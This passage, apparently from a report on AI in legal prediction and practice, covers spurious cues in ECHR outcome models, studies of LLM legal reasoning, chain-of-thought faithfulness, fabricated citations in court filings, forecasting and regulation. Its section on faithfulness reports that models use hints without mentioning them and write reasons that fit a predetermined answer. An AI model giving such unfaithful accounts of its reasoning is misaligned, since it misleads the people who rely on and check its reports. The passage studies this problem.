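*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, the 2022 study mentioned earlier, tried to correct what the model relied on. The researchers trained very small decision trees to predict outcomes from single words. They repeatedly noted the words the trees used, removed them and trained new trees. An expert on the Court then sorted these words by whether they could be part of a legal argument.

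The word "represented" was one of the strongest irrelevant cues. It appeared in 68% of the training cases labelled as non-violations but only 17% of the violations. Most of these "non-violations" were inadmissible applications, which the Court had rejected without deciding whether anyone's rights were violated, for example because they arrived too late. The facts section in those documents opens with a standard sentence that names the applicant and the lawyer who represented them. Other judgments put this information in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out. Adding "represented" to the facts of a violation case could flip a neural network's prediction.

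Paragraph numbers revealed the answer too, because the facts start at a lower number in inadmissible cases. The researchers also treated text length and the country involved as distractions.

They deleted the paragraph numbers and dealt with the other cues through adversarial training. This adds small classifiers that try to guess the country, the length and the presence of the listed words from the model's vector for the case. Training adjusts the encoder to minimize

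L(outcome) − λ₁L(country) − λ₂L(length) − λ₃L(words)

where each L is a prediction error and each λ sets how much that cue counts. Because of the minus signs, the encoder improves its total by making the cues hard to guess while still predicting the outcome.

The table shows how many of the model's top paragraphs matched those an expert had marked, again taking as many as the expert had.

| Prediction task | Random paragraphs | Original model | Cues suppressed |
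|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2% | 29.7% | 34.5% |
| Articles the applicant relied on | 36.7% | 39.1% | 44.8% |
| Articles the Court found violated | 36.7% | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| The same, with the applicant's articles as input | 36.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% |

Agreement rose by about four to six points but stayed below 50% on every task. On the first task, the original model's choices were barely better than random. These figures come from 25 test cases for the first task and 50 for the others, with one expert marking each set. Nobody had measured how closely two experts would agree, so it isn't clear how high the scores could go.

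The changes barely affected prediction scores. On the first task, macro-F1 rose from 81.2 to 81.5. The model may have switched to legally relevant signals, or to irrelevant cues that weren't on the list. The researchers suspect that it switched at least partly to unlisted cues.

The findings also cast doubt on HIER-BERT's 2019 macro-F1 of 82.0, because it comes from the same dataset. Namazov and colleagues count only 382 real non-violations among the 1,024 supposed ones in the test set. HIER-BERT probably earned part of its score by telling rejected applications apart from decided cases. When the 2022 researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test texts without retraining their original model, its macro-F1 dropped from 81.2 to 51.2.

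### Are an LLM's legal reasons sound?

An LLM can write its reasons in ordinary sentences, which look much more like a judgment than highlighted paragraphs do. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) trained LLMs to produce a prediction and an explanation together, using Indian cases with explanations by legal experts. *Vichara* (2026) uses that paper's test set of 3,044 cases alongside the 56 cases from ILDC. Comparing a model's text with an expert's can show whether the model gives similar reasons, but not whether those reasons led to its prediction.

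Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, examined soundness more closely by having GPT-5.4 assess 30 recent Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression. The Court decides such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, then whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. The model received the facts and relevant national law from each judgment, plus a list of the precedents the Court had cited.

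Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared the model's reasoning with the Court's in 22 of the cases. Three LLMs also marked the answers. The researchers tried one prompt without guidance on how to reason, one based on the Court's official guide, and one with the four steps written out by an expert.

| Prompt | Thoroughness, marked by students (out of 5) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
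| No guidance | 3.95 | 82% |
| Court's guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 77% |
| Always "violation" | – | 77% |

Better reasoning didn't come with more accurate predictions. The difference between 82% and 77% accuracy is a single case, and a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well. Marked answers averaged 4.27 for thoroughness when they predicted the outcome correctly and 4.20 when they didn't.

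The model nearly always included all four steps, even without guidance, and every paragraph it cited existed. But it reached vague conclusions where the Court was firm, relied too much on what national courts had said, and treated the last step superficially. It also cited about 21 paragraphs of facts per case, compared with the Court's 13.

In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, for example, a prison withheld internet printouts on physiotherapy and real-estate management that a prisoner's family had sent him. With the expert's prompt, the model wrote that the facts strongly suggested the interference was unlawful. That finding should have settled the case in the prisoner's favor, but the model went on to the remaining steps anyway. The Court found the interference lawful, partly because the parties agreed that it was, information that wasn't available to the model. The Court also accepted that staff couldn't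 reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages, a practical point missing from the model's analysis.

Raina and colleagues call the reasoning complete in structure but shallow in substance. The students judged it more favourably, but they agreed poorly on exact scores, partly because they rated almost everything highly. With such noisy marks and only 22 cases, a modest link between good reasons and correct outcomes could have gone unnoticed. The expert's prompt, as printed in the paper, also appears to get the legal test backwards, because it instructs the model to predict a violation if the interference *was* necessary. If the model received those words, its accuracy with that prompt is hard to interpret.

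The LLM judges agreed with one another more than the students did. But their thoroughness scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33), so they would be a poor substitute for human readers here.

This study can't show whether the reasons GPT-5.4 gave were the ones that led to its decisions. The model generated an average of 1,700 to 3,550 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, and OpenAI returns at most a short summary of it. The students read only the finished assessment.

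### Do the written steps show what drove the answer?

Reasons that an LLM writes after its verdict can't have produced that verdict. Reasons that come first, often called a chain of thought, can influence the verdict because they become part of the input. But something else in the prompt may still determine the answer, and the model may then write steps that fit it. GPT-4o may have done this in the war crimes appeal, where its justification changed with each judicial philosophy but its verdict didn't.

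Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favors answer B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the remark in its written steps, those steps omit something that changed the answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes this research. Turpin and colleagues showed that LLMs often use such hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, also rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them.

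Researchers dispute how much this proves, as the titles *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) suggest. The second paper argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can leave out one influence and still report others correctly, as people's explanations do. This is a fair point about ordinary questions, but it is less reassuring if the missing influence is a party's sex or nationality, because a losing party would want to challenge that influence.

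These tests are also difficult to mark. Searching for the hint's words isn't enough, because a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used an LLM to judge whether the reasoning steps acknowledged the hint's influence, and the LLM agreed with human markers on 80 of 100 answers. Small differences in reported omission rates therefore mean little.

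Most of this evidence comes from general questions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) is the most direct legal test of whether a model's verdict depends on the law it cites. The researchers kept the facts of a Strasbourg case fixed and changed the article in question, for example from the right to private life to the ban on torture. They tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on this and three other legal tasks.

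The models named the correct legal authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, which was easy because the prompt required them to name one. Changing the authority changed the verdict much less often, in 30% to 77% of cases on two of the tasks, Strasbourg cases and US Supreme Court topics. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it.

The raw percentages understate how well the models do, because the correct verdict can be the same under both articles. In the comparison between private life and torture, 15 of the 30 cases were violations. If those were violations of the right to private life, and none of the 30 cases involved torture, a perfect model would change its verdict in only 15 cases, or 50%. Six models changed theirs in 31% to 59% of cases, and with so few cases, only one was clearly below 50%. Sadhu and colleagues report that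 their conclusion also holds in a fairer test, which uses only cases where the two correct verdicts differ.

On another task, the models chose which of five legal holdings fitted an extract from a US decision. Replacing the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed their choice at most 22% of the time. This may not be a fault, because the rest of the extract could still point to the right holding.

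The researchers also reworded the question about private life without changing its meaning. For every model tested, this changed fewer verdicts (14% to 23%) than changing the article did, so the cited article had some influence. A model made for legal reasoning, which the researchers had to reproduce themselves, changed its verdict no more often than most of the others. None of the seven models is a leading system of late 2026, so the size of the problem in the models lawyers use most is still unknown.

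### Judges may rationalize too

One reply is that judges are not held to this standard either. A judge may reach a decision by intuition and look for legal grounds afterwards. Medvedeva and McBride point out that even the facts in a judgment are a selection that fits the outcome. If the judges in the war crimes experiment were moved by sympathy for the defendant, they could hardly have given that as a legal reason. A judge's written reasons may therefore also be an unreliable guide to how the judge decided.

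A judge's stated reasons are useful even if they don't reflect how the judge reached the decision. An appeal court can overturn a decision because its stated reasons are wrong in law. Lawyers can cite those reasons in later cases, and a judge who departs from them may have to explain why. An LLM's reasons create no such commitment unless a person or an institution adopts them. Otherwise, the model may give a different reason the next time it is asked, and nobody has to explain the change.

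How much faithfulness matters therefore depends on the use. A lawyer who asks for the best argument for the forklift driver needs a sound one, and can check it without knowing how the model produced it. An authority that lets a model decide claims needs to know what drives its decisions, because it has to rule out unlawful influences and predict how the model will treat the next claimant. The model's stated reasons aren't enough for that, but researchers can change one fact and run the same case hundreds of times. This is an advantage over judges, who can't consider a case afresh once they have decided it.

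### Models that people can read

Another answer is to use a model whose workings people can inspect, such as a short decision tree or a classifier that gives each phrase a weight. The tree or the weights produce the prediction, so they explain it faithfully. Such models can be almost as accurate as more complex ones. In the 2022 Strasbourg study, decision trees using single words performed nearly as well as BERT.

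That result also shows the limits of such models. The trees did well partly because of words like "represented". Saying that an application failed because the text says the applicant was represented would accurately describe how the model reached its prediction, but no court could accept it as a reason. Inspecting a simple model is a good way to find such faults, as it was with the giveaway phrases in employment cases, but it doesn't supply legal reasons if the model never used any.

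A model can instead use factors that have legal meaning, such as whether the applicant had a lawyer at trial. The system for fair-trial cases described earlier works this way, but its users must answer questions that only a judge can settle. RLJP's rules for Chinese crimes are also readable, but an LLM decides whether the facts satisfy each condition, so readers still can't see how the hardest part of the decision is made.

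Readable systems are most convincing where the law is close to a calculation. For example, an LLM can translate a tax statute and a client's facts into Prolog. The program then calculates the tax, and an adviser can check each line for translation errors, such as a missed exception. This method would help little with a test like "necessary in a democratic society", because someone would first have to decide what counts as necessary.

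## Errors and safeguards when lawyers and courts use these systems

The lawyer who used the model, any colleague who signs the document, the lawyers on the other side, and the judge all have a chance to catch a model's mistake before it affects a lawsuit. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyers who should have caught the mistake at first defended it.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, summarizes the case of two New York lawyers whose client had an injury claim against the airline Avianca. The lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that don't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted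 copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes him as writing, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The phrase "existing law" comes from Rule 11 of the federal court rules, under which anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

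### False quotations from a specialist tool

The lawyers in *Mata* had used a general chatbot, and legal software vendors presented their products as the solution. In 2023, Casetext advertised that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts", according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters has since bought Casetext, and CoCounsel is now part of Westlaw.

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found errors in a brief drafted with CoCounsel. The defendant had pleaded guilty and was appealing a longer sentence for a leading role in drug trafficking. The court had appointed his lawyer at public expense because he couldn't afford one. A member of the lawyer's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and the lawyer then worked on it for six hours. The judges became suspicious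 partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

The authorities in question were all real, but the brief attributed three made-up quotations to them. It also misdescribed two earlier decisions. It said the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had overturned an increase, but on a counting question unrelated to Farris's case. The defendant there had conceded that he was a supervisor, while Farris disputed that he was one.

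The lawyer admitted that he hadn't properly checked the draft. He had never been disciplined in his 40-year career. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the disciplinary authorities. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

One case can't establish an error rate for CoCounsel. The opinion doesn't settle whether the software found these decisions and misread them or wrote about them without consulting them. The hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues measured don't help here because they are for earlier products.

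### Invented cases on both sides

Two months later, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), Judge Sharion Aycock of the Northern District of Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case. It was a simple dispute in which a lawyer, Tom Withers, claimed that the city owed him fees. Aycock couldn't find six of the cases cited in three filings, four cited by the city's side and two by Withers's. She raised the matter on her own initiative, so the opposing lawyers evidently hadn't served as a check on each other.

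Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and a local lawyer, whom the court's rules make responsible for the conduct of the case. The lead lawyers used AI and didn't check the results. The filings carried the local lawyers' signatures, although neither had checked the citations or knew that AI was involved.

A policy or a warning can achieve little. The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a firm that required its lawyers to verify AI output. The firm's research tool was designed for the states where the firm usually practiced, which didn't include Mississippi. Withers's lead lawyer apologized at a hearing in January 2026 and said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases. In March, she filed two documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

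The city's lead lawyer stressed that her legal propositions were correct even though the cases she cited weren't real. Aycock gave her no credit for this. An earlier ruling had called such a result "a stroke of pure luck", and giving credit for it would encourage confident lawyers to skip checking their citations.

The lead lawyers had to pay $2,500 and $3,500, and Aycock barred them from her district for two years. The local lawyers paid $1,000 each. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) notes that the judge hadn't accused the clients of wrongdoing. They still lost their March trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers. The judge would dismiss Withers' case if he neither found a lawyer nor told the court he would represent himself.

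Penalties for similar conduct vary a good deal. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that two lawyers in a Delaware case had to pay $3,000 sanctions. The local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it, paid nothing. The Ninth Circuit was much harsher in *LNU v. Blanche*, where it suspended two immigration lawyers, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The invented cases and quotations in their briefs had been defended as typos.

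### Why a real case is harder to check

As with the Lexis and Westlaw errors described earlier, a lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up but has to read a real one to see that a brief misdescribes it. A false quotation is harder to catch than an invented case but easier than a misdescription, because the lawyer only has to search the opinion for the quoted words. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* adds that a lawyer who only skims a case may miss a misdescription, because the case may concern a related area of law.

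Some attempts to correct an error make it harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal statements in the brief. Without the quotation marks, a reader has no exact words to search for.

Courts may now be seeing more of these subtler errors. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. If lawyers have learned to look up case names but still don't read the cases, invented cases could become rarer while other errors go unnoticed.

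### What 2,334 cases can and can't show

Charlotin's database, the main source for the scale of the problem, listed 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and, with a few exceptions, mere allegations.

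The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

Part of the fall comes from delays in adding cases. Without the 117 newest cases, the database contains 2,217 from before October. But Vaquill AI (2026) found only 2,184 cases in total after the October 10 update, so at least 33 older ones must have been added later. That is too few to explain the drop from 462 to 376, but it makes the last two figures provisional. Courts also rule long after the mistakes occur. The Mississippi lawyers filed their briefs in November 2025, and the judge sanctioned them in June 2026.

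The count can't show how often AI leads to a false filing, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) makes a rough comparison between about 955 documented cases and some 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000. But the rate for briefs written with AI could be far higher, because many of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI and no legal argument, and the 955 include only the errors that courts caught and recorded.

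The missing denominator also prevents fair comparisons between groups. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which includes suspected cases, attributes 64% of its entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't show who makes more mistakes. Almost a quarter of the entries come from the Employment Tribunal, where someone like the forklift driver might well represent himself. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. This could mean that chatbots are riskier than legal products, or only that more people use them.

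Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, but the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating", when the database listed 239 US cases involving lawyers. The two views can be reconciled because such errors can be rare among all court filings and still take up a great deal of a court's time whenever one appears.

### Errors in judges' own orders

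Judges' offices have made similar mistakes. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including false quotations. The judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with drafting. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. Neals then put his office's ban on such tools in writing, and Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

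An invented case can also end up in a court order through a lawyer, because American judges often sign orders that one side has drafted. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had apparently prepared. The order relied on two cases that don't exist, and the wife had to appeal to get it overturned. Once a judge signs, the false citation is part of a court order, which the other party has to obey or spend money challenging.

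The federal courts' Administrative Office issued interim guidance at the end of July 2025. It allows judges and their staff to use AI but warns them not to delegate decisions to it, and recommends that they independently verify its output. Justice Barrett said in May 2026 that the Supreme Court doesn't use AI at all, out of concern for security rather than accuracy (Fischer, 2026, *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns*).

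### How forecasts affect lawsuits

A wrong forecast is less visible than a false citation, because lawyers use forecasts mainly outside the courtroom. Some use them to prepare for oral argument. Neal Katyal, who argued the tariffs case before the Supreme Court, practiced with a Harvey model trained on 25 years of the Court's papers. Fischer quotes his claim that the model predicted the justices' questions "almost verbatim". This is one advocate's account of one case, and it doesn't include the number of predicted questions that the justices never asked. A wrong prediction does little harm here, because the lawyer has only prepared an answer that wasn't needed.

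Forecasts can have a larger effect on settlement. In the earlier example, the forklift driver's claim was worth $50,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. He put his chances at 80% and the company put them at 30%, so no payment suited both. If a forecast persuaded both sides that his chance was 50%, the driver would accept anything above $15,000 and the company would pay up to $35,000. Stiglitz cites an experiment by Chen and Niblett in which forecasts brought people's expectations closer together.

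If the forecast is wrong, the two sides may still settle, but for the wrong amount. Suppose the driver's real chance is 50% and the model puts it at 30%. The settlement range then runs from $5,000 to $25,000, and a payment in the middle gives him $15,000, which is $10,000 less than the $25,000 he would have received with a correct forecast. He will probably never find out about the error, because the case doesn't go to trial.

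Litigation funders, who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the winnings, have an even more direct use for a forecast. If a funder would pay the driver's $10,000 costs for 30% of a $50,000 award, it breaks even only if his chance p satisfies

p × 0.30 × $50,000 = $10,000

which gives p ≈ 67%. A model that underestimates his chances could therefore keep him out of court altogether if he can't pay for the case himself.

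### Cases that would change the law

Stiglitz sees both benefits and a drawback in accurate forecasts. He argues that people can obey the law only if they know what it requires, and that a ruling that makes companies liable prevents harm only if other companies expect the same treatment. Good predictions would help people avoid disputes and settle the rest, leaving judges more time for difficult cases.

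A model learns from past decisions, so its predictions reflect the law as it has been. Stiglitz gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that a majority of the justices would overturn the precedent that allowed segregation. Stiglitz thinks a model would plausibly have predicted that Marshall would lose. If parties relied on such forecasts, fewer of them would bring the cases that give courts a chance to change the law.

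Most legal change comes from smaller cases, in which a court decides that an old rule doesn't fit new facts. The forklift driver's case, about whether the law protects a complaint made only to a supervisor, could be one of them. If he settled, he would be paid, but the next worker would face the same uncertainty and future models would have no ruling to learn from. Stiglitz suggests that forecasts might then get worse until the parties misjudged their chances and went to court more often again.

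This argument is theoretical, and its main example partly counts against it. Marshall went ahead despite his doubts, because organizations that bring test cases are not only trying to win money. Stiglitz accepts this and expects legal change to slow rather than stop. The danger seems greatest for ordinary claims like the driver's, where neither the client nor a funder has much reason to pay for a precedent that mainly benefits others.

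Judges could also come to rely on forecasts. Chief Justice Roberts has said that it might take "a great deal of courage" for a judge to decide against a confident prediction. If judges followed the model, its accuracy would rise even if the model hadn't improved, and old mistakes would be harder to correct.

Stiglitz proposes that courts control how predictable they are by choosing what to publish and when. An appeals court can choose when to name the judges who will hear a case. The D.C. Circuit does so about two months before argument, partly to encourage settlements, while the Fourth Circuit waits until the morning of argument. Courts could also issue unsigned opinions or stop publishing dissents, as France's highest administrative court does. These steps would deprive models of useful data, but they would also deprive the public of that information about how judges decide.

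### Rules on judicial AI and on profiling judges

France restricts the use of the data instead. A 2019 law bans reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices, and violations can lead to prison. The ban would cover a French version of Stiglitz's forecasts for each justice, but a model can still predict outcomes from the facts of a case. The ban protects individual judges from pressure, but it also makes it harder to find out whether similar people get different treatment from different judges.

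The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if a judicial authority is meant to use it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case. Systems for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are exempt. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. This category covers tools for judges, so a lawyer's drafting tool like the one in *Farris* would generally fall outside it.

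The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

In the United States, most safeguards come from duties lawyers already had. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit listed steps that lawyers may need to take, including checking AI output, protecting confidential information, considering whether to tell the client, setting a firm-wide policy and billing honestly for the time. The court also held that a lawyer can't leave the supervision of AI drafts to staff. Some rules are more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities exist and are accurately cited.

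### What each safeguard would have stopped

The usual safeguards differ in which errors they catch:

| Safeguard | Invented case | False quotation from a real case | Real case misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each citation | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Search for each quotation | Caught if the brief quotes it | Caught | Missed |
| Read each cited case | Caught | Caught | Usually caught |
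| Disclose the use of AI | Reader warned | Reader warned | Reader warned |

Looking up the citations would have taken minutes and exposed the invented cases in *Mata* and in Mississippi. It would have missed the errors in *Farris*, which could be caught only by searching for the quotations and reading the two decisions.

Disclosing AI use doesn't correct errors by itself, but it can help judges decide which filings to check more closely. The file name in *Farris* was in effect an accidental disclosure, and it made the judges suspicious. Disclosure becomes less useful as AI use becomes normal, because a judge learns little from it if nearly every brief includes one. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work.

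Human review also requires more than having a person involved. Farris's lawyer spent six hours on the draft, and every faulty filing in Mississippi had two lawyers' signatures. Wingate's requirement to attach the cited cases is a stronger safeguard than a general duty to check, because a missing case is obvious. But the copies must come from a legal database, because the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies that ChatGPT had written.

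None of these cases measures how well human checking works, because errors that a lawyer corrects before filing don't appear in court records. One could test this directly by giving lawyers drafts with planted mistakes and counting how many they find. They might not find them all, since the Polish examiners described earlier thought at first glance that the models' flawed judgments looked right. Software can help with a first check, but in Demir and Canbaz's test, LLMs accepted about 15% of claims that weren't in the cited decision.

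The comparable safeguard for forecasts is to withhold them when the model's confidence is low. In the study by Lera and colleagues, this would have left highly accurate forecasts for only about one document in twenty, so most clients would get no forecast. It also wouldn't address Stiglitz's concern. A model trained on decades of rulings that upheld segregation might have predicted with high confidence that Marshall would lose, and the safeguard would not have withheld that forecast.
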